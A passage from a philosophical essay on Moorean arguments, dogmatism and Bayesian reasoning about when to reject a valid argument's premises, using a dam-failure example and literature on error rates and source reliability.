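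Stroud thinks Moore is in the apprentice's position. But the apprentice's only evidence is the list, so a doubt about the list undermines all his evidence. Likewise, Sarah's confidence that she would have her drinks came entirely from her beliefs about rain and seating. Moore's memory of breakfast, by contrast, does not come from a theory of time, and McTaggart's premise gives him no new reason to distrust it. Stroud's comparison is stronger when the sceptic questions perception and memory in general, because Moore then has nothing else to support his belief that he has hands.

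### Rejecting an argument without finding the false premise

Lycan holds that Moore need not say which of McTaggart's premises is false, or even know exactly what they are. Kelly (2008) similarly says in *Common Sense as Evidence* that the rational response to a valid argument may be to stop believing that the premises are all true, "now that we see where they lead".

This is correct but incomplete. In the earlier example of five independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, and a conclusion with a probability of 0.01, the reasoner has good reason to reject the argument but cannot single out a premise to reject.

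She still has reason to look further. Suppose she checks four of the premises and finds them true. All the doubt now falls on the fifth, whose probability drops to 0.08, while the probability of the conclusion rises from 0.024 to 0.092. If she then confirms the fifth as well, she has to accept the conclusion. She would not have found this out if she had refused to examine the premises. Moore loses little by refusing, since nobody knows how to check a premise about the nature of pastness by observation, but someone who refuses to examine empirical premises could lose a great deal.

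Michael Williams complains that Moore's reply to scepticism, even if it succeeds, does not show what is wrong with sceptical arguments. Lehrer (2017), in *Common sense and skepticism*, credits the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid with seeing that defending common sense against Hume also required a better theory of how the mind works and what justifies our beliefs. Lycan agrees that knowing what is wrong with sceptical arguments would be valuable, and recommends Harman's proposal to collect attractive ones and work out which premise of each to deny. But he thinks that someone can be justified in rejecting an argument before knowing what is wrong with it, just as the tenant could be sure that she had misread a digit without knowing which one.

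### Keeping full confidence

Kelly describes two cases in which a person receives evidence against something he knows. In the first, he learns that a coin is fair by tossing it many times and getting the proportion of heads he would expect from a fair coin. He keeps tossing, and it lands heads so many times in a row that the overall result would be very unlikely for a fair coin. It would be dogmatic for him to reason that, because the coin is fair, any evidence to the contrary must be misleading and he can ignore the run of heads.

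The second case is a real one. Kelly's family regularly receives letters addressed to a Frederick Jacobs, whom none of them has met. The letters are evidence that Jacobs lives there, and a stranger who saw them in the letterbox would reasonably conclude that he does. Kelly dismisses them because he knows who lives in his house.

Kelly explains the difference using an idea of Harman's. The run of heads destroys the tosser's knowledge that the coin is fair, so he can't use that knowledge to dismiss the evidence. Kelly, by contrast, still knows who lives in his house after the letters arrive. Whether a belief can be used to dismiss new evidence depends on how well supported the belief is once that evidence is in.

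The same test applies to arguments. Suppose Moore has a credence of one in a billion that he has no hands, and a credence of 0.9 in the premises of some argument that he has none. If he initially treats the premises and the conclusion as independent, discovering that the argument is valid raises his credence in having no hands about tenfold, to one in a hundred million, which is still low enough for him to carry on as before.

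Suppose an engineer argues that a dam above a village will fail within ten years. A villager gives his premises a credence of 0.9 and the failure 0.02. When she sees that his argument is valid, her credence in the premises falls to 0.15 and her credence in the failure rises to 0.17. She can say, as Moore does, that one of the premises is probably false. But she now thinks the dam is more than eight times as likely to fail as she did before, and she might well decide to move.

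A Moorean argument therefore justifies keeping full confidence in the denial of a conclusion only if the conclusion was so improbable to begin with that even a large proportional increase in its probability makes no practical difference. It is not enough to be more confident of the denial than of the premises.

### Principles and particular cases

A sceptic might reply that her premises seem more certain to her than Moore's hands. If the Moorean relies only on a comparison of certainty, he can then do little more than report a different ranking. In an earlier paper, from 2005, Kelly argued that Moore's deepest point is about philosophical method. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, reconstructs and criticises the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

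1. The sceptic relies on a general principle about knowledge, such as that a person who knows something must also know that every possibility incompatible with her knowing it is false.
2. This principle conflicts with a great many judgments about particular cases, such as Kelly's judgment that he knows his own name.
3. To win, the sceptic must hold that her principle is credible at the outset and remains so after people notice these conflicts.
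4. Philosophers do not protect general principles in this way elsewhere. Most of them stopped defining knowledge as justified true belief when Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples. (Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time but does not know it.)
5. Some particular judgments are credible enough to make it reasonable to reject any principle that conflicts with them, so the sceptic's method is mistaken.

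Pickavance objects that the sceptic can use the Moorean method to defend her own principle. Treating a claim as a Moorean fact means adopting a policy of rejecting every argument against it and predicting that no argument will rationally undermine it. Pickavance also points out that philosophers often let principles override cases. For example, few give up the law of non-contradiction because the sentence "This sentence is false" seems to be both true and false.

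He still expects the sceptic to lose almost every time, because her principles are much less plausible than the claim that he knows he has hands. The outcome therefore depends on which claim is more plausible, which seems right. The tenant's reading of 52,000 was a judgment about a particular case, and she was right to give it up because of what she knew about small flats in general. Judgments about cases often deserve priority in philosophy because they have better support than the principles they conflict with, but being about a particular case is not enough by itself.

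### A listener with no opinion

Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, considers a listener who has no opinion yet on an argument's premises or conclusion. One philosopher reasons by modus ponens, and another replies by modus tollens. If both are reasonable, the listener has no grounds for siding with either. Williamson calls an argument that people can reasonably resist just by denying its conclusion a "pantomeme", and fears that very many philosophical arguments are pantomemes.

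Mathematicians mostly avoid the problem because they can prove their premises as well as the step to the conclusion, while philosophers can often prove only the step. Appealing to intuition does not help, because an opponent with grounds for doubting the conclusion can suspect that an innocent-looking premise is stronger than it appears. Appealing to evidence does not help either, because the two sides disagree about what the evidence is.

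Williamson offers two remedies. The first is to ask which side normal informal standards of what is reasonable support, which a questionnaire can help to identify. His main example concerns two principles about credence. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, people should match their credence in an event to its known chance if they have no other relevant information. Under the Principle of Indifference, they should give a credence of one half to a simple claim on which they have no evidence. Williamson and his colleagues proved that the first principle, together with two extra conditions, implies the second. Their critics doubt the extra conditions, and one can read them as reasoning backwards from a rejection of the Principle of Indifference.

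Williamson and his colleagues defend the conditions with a questionnaire about a goat farmer who knows that the next goat, Ashley, has a 0.7 chance of being brown. Her credence that Ashley will be brown should be 0.7, and it should stay there if she learns some claim *F* with no known bearing on Ashley, such as that another goat has escaped. It should also stay at 0.7 if she learns only that Ashley will be brown if and only if *F* is true, and has no other evidence about *F*.

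These answers sound harmless, but together they determine her credence in *F*. Call it *f*. Once she learns that the two claims are either both true or both false, her credence that Ashley will be brown should be

0.7*f* / (0.7*f* + 0.3(1 − *f*))

which equals 0.7 only if *f* is 0.5.

Williamson argues that normal standards support the farmer's answers but not rejecting the Principle of Indifference, so the burden of proof moves to the critics. But the critics can use the formula to reply. If the farmer had given *F* a credence of 0.9, learning the link should have raised her credence in a brown goat to about 0.95. Her last answer is right only if she already gave *F* a credence of one half, and the critics say she is not obliged to do that.

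Williamson applies the same remedy to scepticism, where it works better. A person who looks at her own hand and refuses to say she knows it is a hand would breach normal standards. Those standards do not appear to support the sceptic's premise that she does not know whether she is a brain in a vat.

Williamson's second remedy is to defend a premise as the best way of making a vague concept exact. For example, the betting argument for obeying the rules of probability relies on interpreting a person's credence as the rate at which she would bet either for or against a claim. Critics object that people do not use the same rate in both directions. Williamson replies that these critics need to offer a better interpretation, and that using two rates makes the theory more complicated and may measure dislike of risk instead of belief.

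Williamson stresses that both remedies only shift the burden of proof, and he admits that an opponent could reverse his argument for the first. Kelly would question whether a justification has to be public. He rejects the idea that something is evidence against a theory only if it would be appropriate to offer it to the theory's defenders. If that idea were right, a sceptic who refused to count anything as evidence for anything else would leave everyone she met with no evidence. If two people each set aside whatever the other does not accept, they are left with the small body of evidence they share, which there is no reason to expect to point to the truth.

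Kelly's reply helps a person who already has good evidence about the conclusion, since she should use all of it even if it would not persuade her opponent. Williamson's listener has no such evidence, so the reply does not help her. Because a bare denial includes no reasons, she needs to hear why one side denies the conclusion.

### From hands to forecasts

Lewis's definition mentions only philosophical arguments, and both Lycan and Kelly think scientists can overturn common sense in a way that philosophers cannot. People once found it obvious, for example, that the earth was flat and motionless. Lycan says that common sense must give way to careful empirical investigation, but need not give way to a metaphysical claim that nobody has offered evidence for.

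Kelly explains that a scientific theory that seems certainly false can become credible if it makes a surprising prediction and people who do not accept the theory can see that the prediction comes true. Suppose the villager's credence in the engineer's theory of what is happening under the dam is 0.01. The theory predicts, with a probability of 0.9, that water will appear at a certain spot on the hillside when the reservoir next fills. If the theory is false, the probability of this is only 0.001. If the water appears, her credence in the theory should rise to about 0.90. Kelly thinks speculative philosophy makes no such predictions. The theory that there are no chairs, for example, does not predict that anyone will find nowhere to sit. He concludes that philosophy is less able than science to overturn common sense, but Susanna Rinard disputes this.

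A person who uses a Moorean argument against empirical premises cannot rely on the weakness of philosophical principles. Her confidence that the conclusion is false must outweigh ordinary evidence. If the conclusion is that a catastrophe will happen, denying it means making a forecast, and a forecast usually has much weaker support than the belief that one has hands.

Moore has several kinds of evidence that he has hands, since he can see and feel them, use them and ask other people about them. Kelly makes a similar point about the theory that there are no tables, mountains or other lifeless objects large enough to see. The theory conflicts with beliefs on very different subjects, which people have reached in very different ways. This variety matters because further evidence of the same kind soon adds little. The theory's implication that there are no twenty-dollar bills counts against it,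 but its further implication that there are no ten-dollar bills adds hardly anything to the case.

The villager may point out that the dam has stood for sixty years. This is real evidence, but it consists of sixty observations of the same kind. She would have much better support if inspectors had also found the concrete sound, instruments had shown no movement in the foundations, and dams of the same design had lasted for centuries on similar ground.

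She also has to ask whether her evidence would still count if the engineer's premises were true. Suppose he says a crack opened under the dam two years ago. For fifty-eight of its sixty years, the dam stood without the crack, so those years show little about how it will behave now. Like the apprentice with his list, she has relied on an assumption that the engineer has given her reason to doubt. She can still dispute that the crack exists, but she cannot use the dam's long record to show that a cracked dam is safe.

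Everyday confidence about the future can also hide small risks. Pickavance describes someone who would say she knows she will not be able to afford a trip to France next summer, but would not say she knows she will lose the lottery, even though winning would let her afford the trip. In ordinary conversation, people ignore such small possibilities without harm. But a villager who says she knows the dam will hold may be ignoring a one-in-fifty chance that it will fail, which was enough for the engineer's argument to raise her credence in a failure to 0.17.

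Williamson's appeal to normal standards does not make up for these weaknesses. He suggests that such standards became established because they helped people survive or achieve other goals, and he allows that people can rely on them only when they do not know that the circumstances are exceptional. If following normal standards leads people to dismiss predictions of disaster, this is some reason to dismiss an ordinary prediction of disaster. It is a much weaker reason when the premises describe a situation that nobody has faced before, because the standards cannot have helped anyone in such a situation.

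Some forecasts come close to the certainty of Moore's belief that he has hands. Suppose an amateur astronomer argues validly, from premises that each look plausible, that the moon will hit the earth next year. Astronomers have tracked the moon for centuries, they can now measure its distance to within centimetres, and the theory they use to predict its path has passed many other tests. Anyone defending the argument would have to explain why all of this was wrong. A listener who knows these facts can reject the argument before finding its mistake, and can remain almost as confident as before that the moon will not hit the earth. The villager could reject the argument about the dam in the same way only if her evidence were comparably strong and varied, and would still support her forecast if the crack were real.

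## The case for judging premises on their own evidence

The engineer had surveyed the ground under the dam and given the villager reasons to think the dam would fail. He could complain that she discounted them without examining them, because she already believed it would hold. If everyone listened this way, arguments would have the least effect on people confident of the opposite conclusion, who have the most to learn from them.

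On this view, a listener should judge each premise by the evidence for it and then accept whatever credence this implies for the conclusion. People usually argue from premises that are easier to check than the conclusion, since otherwise the argument would be of little use. A geologist can look for a crack under a dam, and an engineer can look up what happened to other dams with similar cracks, but nobody can check now whether the dam will be standing in ten years. It seems backwards to let an opinion about the conclusion overrule the results of checking the premises.

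### Philosophical assumptions in science

Lycan and Kelly allow that science can overturn common sense but doubt that philosophy can. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, argues that if science can do it, so can philosophy. Her main example is special relativity. We ordinarily think that if two people brush their teeth at the same time, this is true absolutely. According to special relativity, two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another, and no frame is more correct than any other. A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, adds that one frame is correct but makes all the same predictions, so no experiment could decide between the two. Most scientists choose special relativity because it is simpler, so they rely on the philosophical principle that simpler theories deserve more credence.

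Rinard adds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. If the case for relativity succeeds, the principle about simplicity must deserve more trust than the common-sense belief it helps overturn. An argument made up entirely of philosophical premises, each at least as trustworthy as that principle, could then overturn common sense too.

One might reply that the success of science supports its assumptions, and that philosophy has no such record. Rinard imagines that the first scientist in history had all the evidence for relativity. This scientist could reasonably prefer the simpler theory, although science had no record of success yet. Another reply is that even science could not overturn a belief as basic as Moore's belief that he has hands. Rinard imagines someone who agrees to donate her hands for a cancer drug, and whose surgeons promise to replace them with perfect copies.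 When she wakes up, her hands look and feel as they always did, but she should still believe that they are copies. In doing so, she assumes that her evidence favours this over the theory that the doctors lied to her.

Rinard's remark about the weakest premise needs the same correction as Lycan's comparison, since small doubts about several premises add up. A common-sense belief can survive an argument even if each premise was initially more credible than the belief. But Rinard's case requires only that a successful sceptical argument be possible, and she does not claim that the sceptic has one. She concludes that nobody can dismiss the sceptic's argument without examining its premises.

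### Which claim is more plausible

Lycan defended Moore by comparing how plausible the premises are with how plausible it is to deny the conclusion. Rinard replies that this comparison can mean several things, none of which supports the Moorean.

Weighing an implausible conclusion against an argument's premises may mean comparing how believable they seem before anyone has thought hard about them. This can mislead. The claim that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers seems obvious, much more so than the principle that two sets have the same size whenever their members can be paired off one to one. But we can pair every positive whole number with its double, so the principle implies that the claim is false. People who think about the matter should keep the principle and give up the claim.

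If the comparison is instead between how believable the claims seem after careful thought, the answer varies from person to person. The sceptic has thought carefully and still finds her premises more believable than the claim that she knows she has hands. The last possibility is that common sense deserves more belief regardless of how believable anyone finds it. Rinard says this just restates the Moorean's position.

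A Moorean can answer this last objection by explaining why common sense deserves more belief, and McPherson's *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (2009) suggests how. McPherson rejects the rule that people should match their beliefs to their confidence, because it would justify wishful thinking. But he treats confidence as indirect evidence, since a careful person's confidence tends to follow the quality of her evidence. He also asks whether people without philosophical training share the belief, how many other beliefs would have to change if it were false, and whether something other than its truth could explain why people hold it. A claim that does well on all these tests has support beyond the feeling that it is plausible. The villager's confidence in the dam does poorly on the last test, since people who live below a dam have an obvious motive to believe it is safe.

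Rinard also answers Kelly's argument that a general principle should give way when it conflicts with a great many judgments about cases. Suppose that whenever a fair coin lands heads several times in a row, a gambler judges that tails is now more likely. He then takes a class and learns the principle that every toss of a fair coin has the same chance of landing heads. The principle conflicts with all of these judgments, but he should accept it and give up the judgments, because they all came from the same confusion. Having many judgments is therefore no reason to keep them if they share a source.

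### Counting the same evidence twice

Rinard's last target is Harman's proposal that people should resolve conflicts among their beliefs by making the smallest change that leaves them simple and coherent. She imagines a villager who has never left home and whose beliefs about the outside world all come from a visitor, Alice, who has described her travels to him. Then his friend Bert, who has an excellent record of spotting liars, tells him that Alice made it all up. The villager should obviously believe Bert, even though this means giving up hundreds of beliefs and disbelieving him would mean giving up almost none. The villager's beliefs about Costa Rican birds, for example, depend on Alice's honesty, so they cannot count as evidence for it. Rinard holds that, in general, the beliefs that depend on a claim are irrelevant to whether one should keep believing that claim.

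The same reasoning can be used to criticize people who reject premises because of a conclusion. If someone found the conclusion unlikely only because she had never considered the premises, or had assumed they were false, her low credence in it gives her no further evidence against them.

Suppose the villager below the dam had a credence of 0.02 that it would fail within ten years, because only about one sound dam in fifty does, and she had never considered a crack. The engineer's survey now persuades her, with a credence of 0.9, that the dam has a crack that will bring it down within that time. Her 0.02 still applies if there is no crack, so her credence in a failure should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.90. The earlier calculation treated the 0.02 as independent evidence, and her credence in his premises fell to 0.15 while her credence in a failure rose only to 0.17. Here the 0.02 is not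 independent, so using it against the crack would be a serious mistake.

She may object that dams seldom fail, which suggests that such cracks are rare. That is a good reason to doubt the survey. If one dam in a hundred has such a crack, and a survey is nine times as likely to report a crack when there is one as when there isn't, her credence in the crack after the survey should be only 0.08. But if her credence of 0.9 already accounts for how rare cracks are, she should not lower it again for the same reason when she learns what the crack implies.

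Now suppose her neighbour has separately measured the dam and found no tilt. Of the dams that will fail within ten years, 95 per cent have already begun to tilt, compared with 5 per cent of other dams. Before she heard about the crack, this measurement would have lowered her credence in a failure from 0.02 to about 0.001. Combined with the engineer's survey, it leaves her credence in a failure at about 0.33. Her credence in the crack also falls, from 0.90 to 0.33, although the neighbour never looked for a crack. Here the implausibility of the conclusion does count against the premise, provided that dams with this kind of crack also tilt before they fail.

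### The dogmatism paradox

A person can also misuse her opinion of a conclusion by dismissing evidence before she has seen it. Saul Kripke described a puzzle about this in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Harman published a version the following year. If I know that a conclusion is false, I know that any evidence for it is misleading, and I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So it seems that once I know the conclusion is false, I may disregard all future evidence for it.

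The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a woman who knows that her car is in the car park. She infers that if her reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like hers towed away, his report will be misleading. When Doug then reports this, she plainly should not ignore him, but it is hard to say where her reasoning went wrong.

Harman answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge a person would need to dismiss it, the same idea that Kelly applied to the coin that kept landing heads. Once Doug has spoken, the woman may no longer know where her car is. Roy Sorensen developed this answer by arguing that some conditionals are useless for modus ponens. Before Doug speaks, the woman knows that if he makes the report, it will be misleading, but learning that he has made it destroys her reason for believing this conditional.

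To see how this happens, suppose she is 99 per cent sure that her car is in the car park. If it is not, Doug will report a towing with a probability of 0.9. If it is, the probability is only 0.01, since he would have to mistake a similar car for hers. Her credence that Doug will either make no report or make a misleading one can then be 0.991. But nearly all of this comes from the 0.981 probability that he will make no report. When he does make one, conditionalization requires her to drop that possibility and rescale the rest, so the probability that her car is still there becomes 0.0099 / 0.0189, or about 0.52.

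So she was almost certain that any report would mislead her, but she was already committed to thinking this barely more likely than not if she received one. By conditionalization, she should adopt that lower credence when the report comes. Her credence could stay the same only if it were exactly 1, and few claims about the world deserve that.

The Encyclopedia adds that some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge, so Harman's answer does not explain why we should heed it. Conditionalization does explain this, because even weak evidence changes a credence slightly, and the changes add up. If someone is 99 per cent sure of a claim and then meets ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, her credence should fall to about 9 per cent, but it will stay at 99 per cent if she dismisses each piece as too weak to matter.

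Kelly points out in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that dogmatism also makes beliefs depend on the order in which evidence happens to arrive. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, a dogmatist believes whichever he happens to consult first and dismisses the other. Conditionalization avoids this, because multiplying the odds by nine and dividing them by nine gives the same result in either order. Likewise, the villager should reach the same credence whether she hears about the crack before or after her neighbour measures the tilt.

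Kripke noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid evidence to keep it from changing what he knew. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason not to do this. He proved, within standard decision theory, that a coherent person will always prefer collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces forerunners of this result to Frank Ramsey and to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

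Suppose the villager would lose £100,000 in a flood and could insure against it for £10,000. If her credence in a failure is 0.02, her expected loss without insurance is £2,000, so she does not buy it. She is then offered a free inspection that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the dam will fail. If the inspector predicts a failure, her credence rises to 0.28 and she should insure. Her expected loss with the inspection is about £780, so she should accept it, even though she is 98 per cent sure that the dam will hold and knows that most predictions of failure will be false alarms.

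Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem is false as a general claim, and examines what its proof assumes. The theorem would not apply here, for example, if the inspector had to weaken the dam by drilling into it. According to the Encyclopedia, there may also be good practical reasons to stop looking for evidence when it is expensive to gather. These exceptions do not justify avoiding evidence merely because one expects to disagree with it.

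A person may still disregard evidence in advance if she has a separate reason to think it worthless. The Encyclopedia's example is an auditor who has reason to expect a biased list of facts. He can ignore the list because he would have expected such a list whether or not the company's accounts were sound.

### Leaving out evidence about the conclusion

The rule against ignoring evidence also applies to the engineer. Rudolf Carnap set out the principle of total evidence in 1950, and Schurz states it as the requirement to conditionalize on all the relevant evidence one has. Evidence about a conclusion is relevant to the premises that entail it. If the villager made the dogmatist's mistake in the opposite direction, judging the crack by the survey without her neighbour's measurement, she would keep a credence of 0.90 when her evidence supports 0.33.

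Judging premises separately can even produce incoherent credences. Suppose a second engineer argues validly that the dam will stand for ten years, and his premises also deserve a credence of 0.9 on their own evidence. A listener who judged each argument by its premises alone would give credences of at least 0.9 both to the dam failing and to its standing. To be coherent, she has to treat each argument as evidence against the other's premises. If the two sets of premises are otherwise independent, her credence in each falls to 0.47.

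Evidence about a result can sometimes give good reason to reject it before anyone has found the mistake behind it. McPherson imagines two friends who add up their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept her answer without rechecking the sums.

Arguments could still change minds, contrary to another complaint. The engineer's argument raised the villager's credence in a failure more than eightfold, even when her 0.02 was independent of the premises. An argument can work without bringing every listener to the same credence. But the complaint is fair against a listener who cannot say why she doubts the conclusion, or who finds that she doubts it because she had already assumed the premises were false.

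### Naming the doubtful premise

McPherson observes that a Moorean reply rejects an argument without identifying where it goes wrong. When the premises are empirical, the person who rejects them can look for the error, and usually should.

Suppose the engineer has two premises, that there is a crack under the dam and that any dam with such a crack fails within ten years. The villager gives each premise a credence of 0.95 and gives a failure within ten years 0.02, and she at first treats all three as independent. Once she sees that the premises entail a failure, her credence in each falls to 0.57. She is then committed to a 43 per cent chance that there is no crack, which a second survey could test. As in the earlier argument with five premises, confirming one premise would lower her credence in the other and raise her credence in the conclusion. She avoids this test if she will not say which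 premise she doubts, or insists that she doubts neither.

Kelly draws a related distinction with an example in which Socrates argues for immortal souls to his friend Cebes, who does not believe in them. Cebes might reason that the argument must contain a flaw because its conclusion is false. Or his disbelief might lead him to examine the argument more closely than he otherwise would, until he finds a word that changes its meaning halfway through. That change in meaning would count against the argument just as much if a believer in immortal souls had pointed it out. Kelly thinks it perfectly legitimate for disbelief to prompt such a search. He adds that people search harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence, as experiments have found, and that those who know they do this should be somewhat less confident of the beliefs that benefit.

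Kelly accepts that a person may sometimes reject an argument even when the search for a flaw fails. Zeno's contemporaries could not say what was wrong with his arguments that motion is impossible, but they were right to reject them because they saw things move every day. The villager has no comparable evidence about the next ten years, so she has much more reason to find out whether there is a crack.

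## The case for suspecting an undetected error

The villager might check the engineer's argument and find nothing wrong. A second survey confirms the crack, the records show that every dam with such a crack failed within ten years, and the conclusion follows. If she still finds it hard to believe that her dam will fail, she may suspect an undetected error, meaning a false premise, an invalid step or a missing consideration. Both surveyors may have used the same faulty instrument, or they may have counted as a crack what would have been recorded as a seam in the earlier cases.

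The earlier calculations assumed that the argument was valid and divided the lost credence among its stated premises. Someone who suspects an undetected error also allows for mistakes she has not identified. She needs reason to think that such mistakes are fairly common, and that they are more likely when the conclusion is strange.

### Calculated risks

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Suppose a report calculates that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. This is really the probability of the catastrophe if the argument in the report is sound, and its authors may have made a mistake. If *X* is the catastrophe and the vertical bar means "given that the argument is", then

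P(*X*) = P(*X* | sound) × P(sound) + P(*X* | unsound) × P(unsound)

In one example, a report's argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at about one in a billion. The argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million, which makes the catastrophe about a thousand times as likely as the report's estimate. If it does happen, the argument was almost certainly flawed.

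This result depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is unsound. If that probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. When an argument for safety is mistaken, the reader is back to roughly the probability she would have given the catastrophe without the argument, because the mistake itself does not make anything dangerous. Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to estimate. When they apply their method to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the earth, they say we have very little idea what it should be.

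### Error rates in science

Ord and colleagues start with retractions to estimate how often arguments are unsound. One statistical model of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many never lead to a retraction. Errors are also surprisingly common in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on it, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

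Small error rates add up in a long calculation. An influential safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, used an argument with around 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

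More recent studies have used AI to search for errors directly. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. The model flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Depending on the venue, between 24 and 36 per cent of papers had at least one flagged mistake that might affect how readers interpret the results. The researchers reviewed 316 flagged mistakes and confirmed 83 per cent. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports error rates of 3.6 to 13.6 per cent, depending on the field, from an automated search of over 65,000 mathematics papers.

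Most of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues found were minor, and a paper with a real error can still reach a true conclusion, so the share of papers with a flagged mistake is probably too high an estimate of how often arguments fail. The retraction rate is too low an estimate. The true rate is then somewhere between about one in a thousand and one in three. A reader who knows nothing else about an argument can't estimate its chance of failure precisely, but one in a million would be too low.

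### Learning about a source from what it asserts

These error rates are the same whatever an argument concludes. A model from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, shows why a strange conclusion should increase suspicion. In the model, a source (an instrument, a witness or a person offering an argument) is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source asserts a claim if and only if the claim is true, while an unreliable source asserts it with a fixed probability, whether or not it is true.

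Suppose the villager gives the engineer a 0.8 chance of being reliable, and thinks that an unreliable engineer would have a 0.2 chance of asserting *C* anyway. To keep the numbers round, let her prior for *C*, the claim that the dam will fail within ten years, be 0.01. He can come to assert *C* in three ways:

| How the engineer comes to assert *C* | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| He is reliable and *C* is true | 0.8 × 0.01 | 0.0080 |
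| He is unreliable and *C* happens to be true | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| He is unreliable and *C* is false | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.99 | 0.0396 |

The total is 0.048. He is reliable only in the first row, so her credence that he is reliable falls from 0.8 to 0.008/0.048, or about 0.17. *C* is true in the first two rows, so her credence in *C* rises from 0.01 to 0.0084/0.048, or about 0.18. She now thinks he is probably unreliable, but she also considers what he told her more than seventeen times as likely as before.

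The formula from Ord and colleagues gives the same answer, 1 × 0.167 + 0.01 × 0.833 = 0.175, if she uses her new credence in his reliability. With the original 0.8, she would have given *C* a credence of about 0.80. So an estimate of the chance that an argument is unsound can start from the error rate for arguments in general, but it must also take account of what the argument concludes.

But an improbable conclusion should arouse suspicion only if the probability that a mistaken argument would reach it is higher than the prior probability that it is true. An assertion multiplies the odds that its source is reliable by the claim's prior probability divided by the probability that an unreliable source would assert it. For the engineer this is 0.01/0.2, which turns odds of 4 to 1 in favor into 5 to 1 against. A newspaper that prints the winning lottery numbers reports something that had a probability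 of one in many millions, but a careless newspaper would have been just as unlikely to print those particular numbers, so readers have no reason to trust it less.

People revise their trust in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants claims such as that drinking plenty of fluids, or taking valium, is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants spontaneously changed their opinion of a source's reliability according to how expected the claim was.

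This can widen disagreements. If the villager's neighbour had started with a credence of 0.6 in *C*, the same assertion would have raised his trust in the engineer from 0.8 to about 0.92. Both would have updated correctly, but they would react very differently to whatever the engineer said next. The villager would also be mistaken to lower her 0.18 again on the grounds that the engineer has turned out to be unreliable, because the 0.18 already takes this into account.

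### Long arguments

A longer argument has more places where an error could go unnoticed. David MacIver illustrates this in *Bayesian reasoners shouldn't believe logical arguments* by imagining a listener who is right about 90 per cent of the things she feels certain of. She feels certain that *A* is true and that *C* is false, and then someone gives her a completely convincing argument that *A* implies *C*. MacIver calculates that her credence in *C* should rise from 0.1 to 0.47. If the argument goes through an intermediate claim on which she had no opinion, her credence in *C* should rise only to 0.34.

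MacIver's figures are somewhat too high, because he keeps her credence in the final step at 0.9 even though the conflict counts against that step as well. If she treats her beliefs about *A*, *C* and each step as independent, she should rule out the possibility that *A* is true, every step is good and *C* is false. With one step, that possibility had a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729, so ruling it out raises her credence in *C* from 0.1 to 0.1/0.271, or 0.37. With two steps her credence rises to 0.29, and with ten it rises only to 0.14.

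The number of steps in an argument is only a rough guide to how likely it is to contain an error, because steps are seldom equally doubtful. A thousand additions by a well-tested computer program are safer than one step that relies on an ambiguous word. Writers can also divide the same reasoning into three steps or thirty. Anyone who treats an argument's length as a reason for suspicion should therefore ask how often the kinds of steps it uses fail, as Ord and colleagues did for calculations.

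### Persuasive arguments

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a different reason for distrust in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. This stopped when he read other unorthodox historians, many of them almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and saw that their theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

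Readers are especially likely to have this trouble because they mostly see arguments that have already persuaded someone. Imagine 1,000 writers each have a surprising theory about the ancient world, and ten are right. Nine of the ten write a convincing book, but so do 99 of the 990 who are wrong, and publishers accept only convincing books. A reader who picks up one of the 108 published books has a one in twelve chance of reading a true theory. Finding the book convincing doesn't improve those odds, because she would have found any of the others convincing too.

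Alexander says that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they sound and keep his prior. This is right if true and false arguments are exactly equally convincing. But in the example, a true theory is nine times as likely as a false one to produce a convincing book, so such a book should raise a reader's credence in the theory from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Alexander also says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument was right, but his reasoning does not support this refusal.

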